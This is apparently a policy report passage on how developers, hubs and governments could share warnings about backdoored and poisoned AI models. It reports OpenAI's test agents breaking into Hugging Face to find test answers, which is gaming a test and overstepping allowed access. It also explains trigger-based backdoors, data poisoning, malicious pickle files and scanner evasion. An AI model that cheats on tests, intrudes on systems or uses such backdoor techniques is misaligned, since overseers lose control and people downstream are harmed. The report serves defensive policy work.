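Banerjee and Aarne want DHS to build a different kind of centre because, they argue, the official plan serves the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop the most capable models. Both groups need warnings, but a power company has to know which product to stop using, while a developer has to know which files to look for in its training data.

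The Action Plan's one sentence about the centre does not exclude developers, although the objection is a reasonable reading of it. Cybersecurity Dive's February report described a centre "for the AI industry" that would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government. Andersen likewise spoke of supporting the industry. Unless the government publishes its plan, outsiders can't tell whether developers would be full members, occasional participants or only a source of information for others.

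Banerjee and Aarne name the members they have in mind:

- **Developers:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- **Data-centre operators:** the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle
- **Government:** the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

Companies would share reports of incidents, technical details of new attacks and early signs of a coordinated campaign. The agencies would share profiles of attackers, evidence linking attack methods to particular countries, warnings about unpatched flaws in the systems used to develop AI, and real-time alerts about operations against the industry. For example, an agency might recognise the accounts behind poisoned files that a developer could not trace.

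Data-centre operators might notice a different part of an attack, such as an intruder copying or replacing stored weights, which leaves no trace in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne also insist that the centre cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, because ordinary ISACs focus on conventional cybersecurity. They think existing antitrust protections may not extend to information about these attacks, and ask DHS to create an explicit safe harbour so that officials do not treat details of an attack as competitively sensitive.

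Useful intelligence could be difficult to get from the agencies because much of it is classified, and the engineers who could search the training data may not have clearance to read it. Companies might also hesitate to give a working trigger to the NSA, which conducts espionage as well as defending American systems and could exploit a backdoor in a foreign company's model. The centre could reduce this worry by letting companies tell agencies about the attacker's accounts and methods while sharing the trigger only among developers.

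The proposed membership would add xAI and the government, which are not in the Forum. It would still leave out the hosts of public datasets, companies that sell training data, smaller developers, and businesses that adapt open models. A backdoor in a downloaded model would mostly harm organisations outside the centre.

### The case for using existing centres

IT-ISAC supports the government's aim but thinks a new organisation would duplicate the work of existing centres. It says it often shares intelligence about AI threats with its members and has dedicated forums for the subject. Other ISACs follow the same threats and know how these affect their own sectors. The government can already send any intelligence it has about AI threats through these trusted channels.

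IT-ISAC also argues that AI is only one of an attacker's many tools. No ISAC exists for phishing or for customised malware. Part of an ISAC's job is to tell members which of all the threats they face are most urgent. A bank that received AI warnings from one organisation and all other warnings from another would have to set those priorities itself.

IT-ISAC's argument is convincing for criminals who use AI to write phishing emails or find software flaws, but much less convincing for backdoors, where the AI model is the target. A bank's security team can respond to an AI-written phishing email much as it would to any other, but it cannot repair a backdoored model and may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on. IT-ISAC consistently writes about "AI-driven" or "AI-based" threats, so it may never have meant its argument to cover attacks on training.

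IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome because a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention. But its concern about duplication should be taken seriously. Companies already have the Forum, their own ISACs and several government channels, and may later have SAFE. Every additional organisation needs legal agreements, secure systems and staff, and must earn its members' trust. A developer with an urgent finding would also have to decide whom to tell, and in what order.

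### Testing both designs on a poisoned dataset

In this invented case, Cedar and Dogwood are large American developers, and Elm is a small company that publishes open models. All three trained models on the same public dataset of financial examples, 300 of which an attacker had poisoned. When a payment reference contains the string "HALDEN-88", the three companies' models classify the payment as legitimate, however suspicious it looks. A bank uses Elm's model to screen payments for fraud.

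Suppose the bank is the first to notice, because the model has approved 40 fraudulent payments with the same reference. It reports them to FS-ISAC, which can ask other banks to search their payment records for that reference. This is ordinary fraud work that requires no knowledge of AI, and it could stop losses the same day. But sharing the reference also reveals the trigger to thousands of people, any of whom could use it against another bank that relies on Elm's model. FS-ISAC would probably be right to share it anyway, with advice to block it.

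FS-ISAC could then pass the warning to IT-ISAC. If Cedar belongs to IT-ISAC, it can search its training data for the string, find the 300 examples and identify the dataset. If none of the three developers belongs, the warning may not reach them, and the bank will know only that Elm's model behaved badly. The bank could contact Elm directly, but if FS-ISAC removed Elm's name to protect the bank's identity, other banks would not know to contact Elm too.

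Under Banerjee and Aarne's design, the bank would not be a member of the centre, but banks often report serious fraud to the FBI, which would be. If FBI agents realised that a model was involved, Cedar and Dogwood could receive the string directly and search for it within hours. The NSA might connect the poisoned files with an earlier operation. Elm and every other bank would still need a separate warning, so the new centre would depend on FS-ISAC to reach them.

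The existing centres would protect banks better, and the new one would probably find the source sooner. DHS could combine these advantages by supporting a small group of developers and testers inside IT-ISAC or alongside it. The group would check whether the backdoor works, and the existing centres would send the warnings. This would cost less than a separate organisation with its own alert system. It would also fit Andersen's wish to avoid duplication, although he has not said it is one of the options.

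Suppose that Cedar finds the poison first, while checking its own training data. Under either design, the centre could send the dataset's address to Dogwood if both companies were members. FS-ISAC could forward the address to the bank the same afternoon, but the bank has never downloaded the dataset and would have no reason to think that the warning applied to it. Unless Elm has published a list of its training data, only Elm can tell the bank that its fraud model was trained on those files.

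## Government channels: incident playbooks, clearinghouses and mandatory reports

A company can report a backdoor to the government whether or not it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or an ISAC. In the invented fraud case, either Elm or the bank could tell CISA about Elm's model. CISA could then warn organisations that neither company knows are using the model. But US federal channels are voluntary, and officials designed the newest of them for flaws in ordinary software.

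### CISA's AI playbook

In January 2025, CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its programme for working with companies and foreign governments. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists helped shape it in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and the data company Scale AI. The playbook is for companies that develop, supply or use AI, so Elm and the bank could both follow it.

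Following the playbook's checklist, the company describes what happened, when and how it noticed, and which AI system was involved. It also reports the known effects, any steps it has taken, and technical traces such as internet addresses. It can attach a Traffic Light Protocol label. Most of Alder's record in the earlier example would fit this checklist, although Alder would have to explain the trigger and its test results in ordinary text.

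CISA staff check the information, compare it with other reports and decide who needs it. They may contact victims directly, pass detection methods to JCDC partners and other agencies, or publish an advisory. The sender's label limits how widely they can share the details. A developer that isn't a JCDC partner might therefore hear nothing until CISA issues a public warning.

The playbook includes a December 2022 case involving PyTorch, a software library that many companies use to train AI models. PyTorch's test version depended on a package called torchtriton. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public site for Python software, and the installation tool installed that copy instead of the genuine one. For about five days, people who installed the test version on Linux could receive code that stole files and login keys. PyTorch's maintainers told users to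 uninstall the test version, renamed the real package and took over the torchtriton name on the public site.

A warning about that package was easy to act on. Users could check its name and installation date within minutes, and an analyst could read its code to see what it stole. Removing the package cleaned the software, but users still had to replace any stolen keys.

A backdoor in model weights would be harder to handle at each of these steps. A file hash would not match fine-tuned copies. Analysts can't read weights the way they read code, so CISA would have to test the model repeatedly with the trigger to confirm the report. Uninstalling the model would protect its user, but a developer that wanted to keep it might have to retrain it. A bank that reaches the model over the internet could do none of this and would depend on the supplier.

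CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but the playbook's usefulness also depends on whether the agency has staff to receive reports. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that President Trump had hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos wants the government to rebuild CISA instead of creating new bodies.

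### The June 2026 order and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants did not duplicate work. It would also confirm the flaws they found and help prioritize repairs and distribute patches.

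The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from several industries, but did not mention backdoored models. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA. At the launch, the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

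Reports enter through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Anyone can use it, anonymously if they wish, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Gold Eagle helps check the reports and remove duplicates. Those that meet the usual requirements become VINCE cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA then works with the supplier on a fix.

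The process normally ends in publication. CISA aims to disclose the flaw at the same time as the supplier and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, and Mondaq reports that VINCE publishes the flaw and a suggested remedy. Publication would warn Elm's customers, including those that belong to no sharing group. But the finder and CISA would have to agree to keep the trigger out of the public notice, at least until users had stopped relying on the model.

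#### Whether a backdoored model is within its scope

The order does not define "software vulnerabilities". A backdoored model could qualify if officials read the phrase broadly, because developers distribute weights as files and run them inside software. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a federal law that defines a security vulnerability as any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". Elm's fraud model is a security control, and the string "HALDEN-88" defeats it. Alder's model, which leaves certificate checks out of other companies' code, also comes close to meeting this definition.

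That definition governs CISA's existing authority, but the order does not adopt it. Even if it did, the definition would exclude many backdoors. A model that recommends one company's products or switches from English to German after a trigger defeats no security control. A secret loyalty that only influenced a model's advice would also be hard to fit under the definition.

The rest of the order supports a narrower reading. It puts the clearinghouse in a section about protecting computer systems and frontier models in a separate section about how well they can carry out cyberattacks. It treats AI as a tool for finding flaws and as a possible danger because of its capabilities, but does not discuss whether someone has tampered with a model. The order could easily have named models in Gold Eagle's list of tasks if Gold Eagle were meant to search them for planted behaviour.

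The lack of an ordinary patch is a weaker reason to exclude backdoors. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate "remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches", and remediation can reasonably mean more than a patch. A developer could block the trigger, return to an older copy or withdraw the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a repair there protects every customer, so there is nothing to distribute. For a downloaded model like Elm's, Gold Eagle could distribute a warning and the hash of a clean replacement, but users would have to replace the model themselves.

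On balance, the text permits Gold Eagle to accept a report on a backdoor that defeats a security control, but probably does not require it to. A flaw in the software that loads a model, such as the one HiddenLayer found in Flair, is clearly within its scope. A poisoned public dataset is probably outside it unless someone can connect the data to a vulnerable product. CISA could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence to its instructions for submitting reports.

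The order also provides for voluntary government access to some frontier models, for up to 30 days before their developers release them to other trusted partners. Officials could use this time to look for backdoors, but the order directs them to measure the models' cyber abilities, which requires different tests. A 30-day search could easily miss an unknown trigger, especially if the government could only send prompts.

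#### The criticism in August

A month after the launch, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle might be too small to make much difference. Its central technology feeds reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon that helps suppliers and the people who find flaws handle disclosures. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, said the center lacked funding for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that submissions could wait weeks or months. The delays would be worse for backdoors because each report would take longer to check.

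Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the concern about validation was somewhat outdated because companies had become better at using AI to separate real software flaws from false ones. That improvement may not help with backdoors, since false alarms were a problem in TrojAI.

Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. A store of working triggers would attract them too. Gold Eagle could reduce this risk by keeping triggers in a separate system, or by leaving each trigger with its finder and storing only the test results.

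Several experts objected to the Treasury's leading role. Moussouris said vulnerability coordination depends on trust, which researchers and suppliers have built over decades with CERT/CC and CISA but not with the Treasury. The administration's choice has some logic because large banks were among the first to use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws. It might suit a case like Elm's, in which a bank notices the backdoor, but a developer with poisoned training data has no obvious reason to go to the Treasury first.

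The experts were more positive about the government's ability to tell infrastructure operators which flaws matter most. Officials may know which industries a foreign intelligence service wants to sabotage. If a backdoor activated only when a model was working on power-station software, the officials' knowledge could help a developer decide how urgently to investigate. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to set a baseline now and publish its successes, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

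### The task force and the advisory council

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force announced in October, may change these arrangements. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four works for CISA, but the agency might still contribute through its parent department, Homeland Security, which Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force* lists among the departments working closely with the task force.

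CISA's absence from the leadership matters because the task force will examine how companies notify agencies of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures. It will also suggest how the government could respond better, including under powers it already has. The task force's report is due within 120 days, around the end of January 2027. It could recommend that developers report confirmed backdoors, but its published instructions don't require it to consider backdoors.

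The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will coordinate cases against people who misuse AI and write guidance on judging companies' compliance programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A developer that discovered an insider's backdoor would probably want the FBI's help, but its lawyers would worry that the same department might also ask why the company's safeguards had failed.

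In June, DHS introduced ANCHOR-CI, a council for discussion between officials and infrastructure companies, without the legal protection its predecessor had. Since AI is not a designated sector, developers would probably have to take part through the information technology sector. The council might be a good place to plan how utilities should respond to a backdoored model, but it would be a poor place to share the trigger for a backdoor in a model still in use.

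### Britain, the European Union and California

British developers can approach two government bodies. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, using access that companies grant voluntarily. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations deal with cyberattacks and can warn others about them. No general British law requires a developer to tell either body about a backdoor. Cloud companies and operators of essential services must report some serious incidents affecting their services to their regulators, but these duties do not cover every flaw in a model.

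The Institute would nevertheless be well placed to confirm a backdoor, because its researchers helped to plant and measure backdoors in the joint study with Anthropic. It could repeat a developer's test and give the NCSC a short warning to distribute. The two bodies would need to agree on who could see the trigger, particularly because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a developer might have the same reservations about it as about the NSA.

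The European Union does have a reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, a company that provides a model with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A serious incident means that an AI system has directly or indirectly led to one of these outcomes:

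- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A backdoor alone does not qualify. If Alder found that its model wrote code without certificate checks, but no attacker had used the weakness, it would probably have nothing to report under this definition. If an attacker had used that code to disable a power network, Alder would have to report the incident once it connected the damage with its model. The report would come too late to protect the network's customers, but it might still help other companies.

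The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in serious disruption of infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. An intruder who edited the weights could trigger the five-day deadline before anyone outside the company was harmed. It is less clear that poisoned text on a public website would, since the attacker doesn't have to enter the company's systems. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

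A 2025 California law on frontier AI also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. One such incident is an unauthorised change to a model's weights that results in death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Some secret loyalties might eventually fit that description, but an ordinary backdoor that a developer finds before it causes harm would not.

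| Channel | Would a developer have to report a backdoor? | Would other companies learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | No | Yes, if CISA warns them and the sender's label allows it |
| Gold Eagle | No | Probably, if officials accept the report and publish it |
| Super Intelligence Force | No, though it is reviewing how agencies receive reports | It has announced no system for passing on warnings |
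| ANCHOR-CI | No | Participants might, in general terms |
| UK bodies | No general duty | Yes, if the NCSC issues a warning |
| EU AI Act | Only after serious harm; signatories of the code also report serious breaches | The Act does not require officials to tell them |
| California's law | Only in a few severe cases | Not directly; the state's yearly summary leaves out names |

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

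None of these rules would clearly have required Alder to report what it found before anyone was harmed. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report every confirmed backdoor in a released model. The Frontier Model Forum objects that companies will share less if an informal warning can lead to a formal duty. An engineer who would have called a colleague at another company might have to ask a lawyer first, and the lawyer might advise waiting. Even voluntary schemes can discourage sharing. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that submits flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

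Voluntary schemes tend to miss the cases that companies most want to hide. A developer may readily report a poisoned website that its filters caught, but it has much less reason to report that an employee planted a backdoor in a model that thousands of customers pay for. If an executive planted it, that person may be able to block the report. The number of voluntary reports therefore cannot show how common such cases are. A legal duty to report would at least give the security team a reason to cite to managers who would rather keep quiet. It would also apply to competitors, so an honest company would not look worse merely for reporting.

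A badly written reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for backdoors. Alder had only a suspicion until it ran its experiments, so a duty that began only with proof would have given it a reason to delete the files quietly and skip the tests. But if any suspicion triggered the duty, the authority would receive many reports about harmless oddities. Lawmakers could instead give companies a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to investigate a credible suspicion about a released model, then require them to report the result or explain why they have none.

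How the duty treats warnings from other companies also matters. Suppose Alder privately warns Birch, and Birch finds the backdoor in its older model. Birch should have to report that finding, but receiving Alder's warning should not by itself oblige a company to report. Reports of near-misses could remain voluntary, as the Forum prefers. These limits would preserve much of the informal exchange between companies, although some companies would still become more cautious.

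Compulsory reports would do little to help other developers if the authority only filed them. The law should therefore require the authority to share the addresses, hashes and affected model versions within a few days, without naming the sender, and to share the trigger with fewer recipients. The authority would also need staff who could test a model, which the UK's AI Security Institute already has but CISA may lack. Without them, it would have to either send out unchecked warnings or hold them back while companies kept using the model.

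## Model hubs and public disclosure

The publisher of an open model rarely has a list of everyone who uses it. Most users download models from a model hub, a public site for models and datasets. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and that more than 200,000 companies use it. Attackers can spread backdoored models through a hub, which is also the most obvious place to warn people who have downloaded one.

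### How a backdoored model spreads

An attacker might upload a copy of a popular model with a backdoor in it, under a similar name. Someone downloads it, fine-tunes it to answer medical questions and uploads the result. Another user makes a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on a laptop. A company then builds that version into a product and gives it a new name. The backdoor can survive each of these steps, but it is not certain to.

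*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example, chosen to show how models spread and not because of any fault, is an IBM language model that had 146 documented descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them came directly from IBM's version. If IBM had found a defect and written only to the makers of those 18, it would have missed the other 128.

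Users also merge models, combining the weights of two or more without further training. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes one common method, in which the merged weights are *W* = *B* + Σ λᵢ(*Wᵢ* − *B*). *B* is the base model that the parents share, *Wᵢ* is one of the fine-tuned parents, and λᵢ is the share of that parent's changes included in the merge. If one parent contains a backdoor and its λ is 0.5, the merged model receives half of the change that created the backdoor. That may or may not be enough for the trigger to work, so the merged model needs its own test. If the backdoor is in the base model, however, merging does not dilute it, because the formula includes *B* in full.

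*Model Merging* (2026) reports that merged models make up roughly 30% of the models on one of Hugging Face's leaderboards for language models. Merged models are often more popular than the models they were made from, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), so a backdoor could reach more people through a merged model than through the original.

### Why removing the original is not enough

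Removing a backdoored model from a hub stops downloads from that page, but models derived from it have their own pages and files, and companies keep private copies that the hub can't reach. Removing the whole page also removes the place where worried users would look for an explanation. It would be better to block the download and leave the page up with a warning.

The hub would then have to find the descendants. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that this is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on the site list no parent. An attacker who re-uploads a backdoored model would have good reason to leave the field blank or name a reputable parent.

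The tool modelDNA compares a sample of a model's weights with samples from known base models to look for the one it was derived from. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. In a test on 15 real models, 13 of which had a parent among the candidates, it identified the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model.

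A scan takes about two minutes. One computer would need 11 years to scan 2.9 million models, but a thousand computers could do it in four days, so a large hub could search for the descendants of a dangerous model. The hub would first have to add that model to the tool's reference database, which covers 37 well-known base models. The tool was also tested on only fifteen models, and Bin Adil and Aamir accept that a determined attacker may be able to disguise a copy. A match shows that one model probably came from another, but not that the backdoor still works, so the hub should ask the owner of a matching model to test it before calling it dangerous.

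### Malicious files and learned backdoors

News reports often use "backdoored model" for two different threats. In one, the model file contains ordinary malicious code that runs on the user's computer, for example to steal passwords. In the other, the model's weights encode hidden behaviour, such as approving fraudulent payments after a trigger. Running a model on an isolated computer gives good protection against malicious code but little against hidden behaviour, because that harm comes from answers that people or other software act on.

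The first threat comes from how some formats store a model. Pickle, a long-established Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file that deletes the computer's contents as soon as someone loads the model. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of how to arrange them, which leaves no room for commands.

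Many people still use pickle files. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads from repositories containing them were rising, even where a safetensors version was available. Publishers often keep the pickle file after converting a model to safetensors, so a careless user can still load it.

Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone changes a repository, and displays scan results from several outside companies. One of them, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions by 1 April 2025. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The company flags anything that could run code, whatever its purpose, so this figure is not a count of attacks.

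False alarms are a serious problem. JFrog (2025), another scanning company, examined the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scans and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. Many warnings came from a common Python function that legitimate models also use. Another 28,000 models, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, carried the milder label "suspicious". JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the solution, so independent confirmation of the 96% figure would be useful, but its examples are convincing.

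JFrog also found dangerous files that the scanners had missed. One model with a "safe" label contained no malicious code of its own, but fetched a second, malicious model when someone loaded it. *DITTO* (2026) reported that existing scanners cannot properly follow one of pickle's built-in ways of referring to code, which gives attackers another way to hide malicious code.

The architectural backdoor, as security companies call it, is an intermediate case. An attacker can add a branch to a model's structure that reacts to a trigger, without training that behavior into the weights. A scanner is more likely to find this branch than a learned backdoor, because the branch is part of the model's visible design.

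| What the attacker planted | File scanners | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Catch many cases, with many false alarms | Keeps it out of the weights file |
| A branch in the model's structure | Some check for it in certain formats | The weights file holds no structure, but code supplied with it might |
| Behaviour that the weights have learned | Not among the attacks that Protect AI and JFrog list | No protection |

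A "safe" label on a hub is therefore almost no evidence that a model is free of learned backdoors. A hub could run a tool like Microsoft's trigger scanner on popular models, but that would take much more computing power than a file scan and would produce false alarms of its own.

### Documented cases

The best-known demonstration of hidden behaviour in a model on a hub is PoisonGPT, from July 2023. Mithril Security, a French company, edited an open model called GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, while its other answers stayed almost unchanged. The edited model's score on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Hugging Face later disabled the page. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked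 about the moon landing could get the false answer. It still showed how easily an altered model could pass for a trusted one.

The confirmed attacks since then have mostly involved malicious code. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that opened a connection to an attacker's computer when someone loaded them. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way, and the site's pickle scanner did not flag them. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the company's report and improved the scanner.

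In May 2026 HiddenLayer reported another malware campaign on the site. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), in a second-hand summary, writes that the attackers' servers overlapped with those used in a separate campaign on npm, a public site for JavaScript software. The case had no CVE identifier. Security companies could connect the two campaigns because the malware contacted servers. A learned backdoor need not do so, which would leave investigators with fewer clues to its author.

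There appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal or a government using a hub to spread a model with a learned backdoor. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because hubs do not routinely look for such backdoors.

### From discovery to public warning

In the invented fraud case from the discussion of sharing centres, Elm published an open model that approved any payment whose reference contained "HALDEN-88". Suppose an outside researcher had found this backdoor before the bank did.

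The researcher first saves a copy of the model, records its version and hash, and tests it repeatedly with and without the string. She then writes privately to Elm, because only Elm can search its training data for the cause. If she suspected that the publisher had planted the backdoor, she would do better to contact the hub first, because a guilty publisher, once warned, could delete the evidence and re-upload the model under another name.

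Next she contacts Hugging Face, which accepts security reports by email. Its staff could block downloads and write to the owners of known descendants, but their file scanners cannot confirm her claim, so they would have to repeat her tests or trust her results. Hugging Face's normal procedure for infected files also suits malware better than backdoors. Its *Malware Scanning* page advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again, but Elm's replacement weights might still contain the backdoor. People who had already downloaded the old version would also see nothing wrong if they checked the repository's page later.

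If Elm does not reply, or if other companies may be affected, the researcher can ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. The coordinator contacts the companies, passes information between them and tries to agree on a publication date. This could be especially valuable here because the researcher does not know that Cedar and Dogwood trained on the same poisoned dataset. The coordinator would learn this only if Elm named the dataset.

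The coordinator may also request a CVE identifier, but the rules are unclear about whether Elm's model would receive one. Without an identifier, people would have to refer to the backdoor by the model's name, which others may have changed when they uploaded their own versions.

The last step, warning users, may be the hardest. People can download most public models without an account, so neither Elm nor the hub can contact everyone who has a copy. A notice on the model's page helps only people who visit it. Protect AI found in an earlier study that users who loaded a flagged model directly through code, as developers often do, received no warning. Hubs could make their download software check for withdrawn models, block the download and explain why. For copies that users have already saved, Elm would have to rely on a public announcement and offer a tested replacement.

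### Bug bounties and shared flaws

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Protect AI runs one called huntr, with a community of more than 17,000 researchers. In October 2024 huntr began paying for flaws in model file formats, and by the following April it had received more than 200 reports, which Protect AI used to improve the scans on Hugging Face. After a private report of a flaw in Keras, a software library for building models, the scanner was warning users about affected models before the flaw became public.

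That programme covers the ways a file can run code. Paying for learned backdoors would be harder, since a dishonest researcher could upload a backdoored model from one account and claim the reward from another. A sponsor could avoid this by paying only for backdoors in models from established publishers, or for detection methods that work on secret test models like TrojAI's. It is also unclear who would pay when a hobbyist with no budget published the model.

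MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, which began in October 2024, lets organisations that have had an incident submit a technical account without identifying details. MITRE then shares the account with a trusted group of contributors. More than 15 organisations worked with MITRE on the wider project, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and FS-ISAC. A company could use the scheme to explain how an attacker poisoned its data or which test exposed a backdoor. It is less suited to urgent warnings about a public model, because most of that model's users are outside the group. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone has reported a backdoor through the scheme.

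Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They note that some flaws, such as certain jailbreaks, affect models from several providers, but a researcher who finds one usually has to contact each company separately. Under their proposal, researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every provider that might be affected.

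The third proposal would help most with a poisoned public dataset. The researcher in the Elm case could send one report, and the centre could ask all large developers whether they had used the data. The centre would need to limit who sees the trigger. It would help less with a backdoor that exists only in one publisher's model, where the main difficulty is finding the people who have copies. The legal promise would matter in both cases, because testing a model for hidden behaviour can break the provider's terms of use.

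### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face later judged the entire intrusion to be an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test by finding the answers. The case shows how a hub and a frontier developer exchanged information during a security incident, although it did not involve a learned backdoor. It also raised the question of whether someone could have altered the models that others download.

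Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, so the announcement may not have alerted it. Either way, Hugging Face could not have privately warned a company it had not identified. Someone who finds a backdoor but does not know who planted it, or who else has the model, has a similar reason to publish early.

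The two companies then investigated together. OpenAI contributed to the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, told the software company JFrog about a flaw the agents had used, and promised to notify the owners of other services the agents had reached. Neither company mentioned the Frontier Model Forum or a sharing centre in its first statement. They appear to have mainly contacted each other directly, which was practical once both knew whom to call.

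OpenAI's and Hugging Face's public accounts needed correcting and combining. OpenAI named JFrog's product, which Hugging Face had described only in general terms. Hugging Face later changed its report to clarify that the agents had used an unprotected service belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Companies that share backdoor reports will make similar mistakes, and recipients need to know when a report has changed.

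On 26 August, OpenAI published further reports, as did two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement is a useful model for other outside reviews, because readers can't judge redactions they don't know about. But the reviewers studied how the agents behaved and did not audit the models on the hub.

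#### Whether anyone altered the hosted models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications. It uses stronger language for the company's own software packages, describing them as "verified clean". The difference may reflect how much the company could check within a few days. The disclosure does not describe comparing every hosted file with a trusted earlier copy.

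Hugging Face later found no unauthorised changes in the software it released and no sign that the agents had written to its database from the machines it examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, rightly calls these "bounded findings", since they cover only the records and machines that investigators looked at. Tampering is also unlikely because the agents were apparently trying to find the test answers, and altering a public model would not have helped them do that.

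An intruder who broke into a model hub could plant a backdoor by changing a model's files. To check for this, the hub could compare each model's hash with one recorded before the intrusion and stored on a separate system. Publishers could also compare the hub's files with their own copies. A match would show that the intruder had not changed the file, but the model could still have had a backdoor when its publisher uploaded it. There may be no trusted copy of an abandoned model, so checking it would depend on the hub's own records being reliable.

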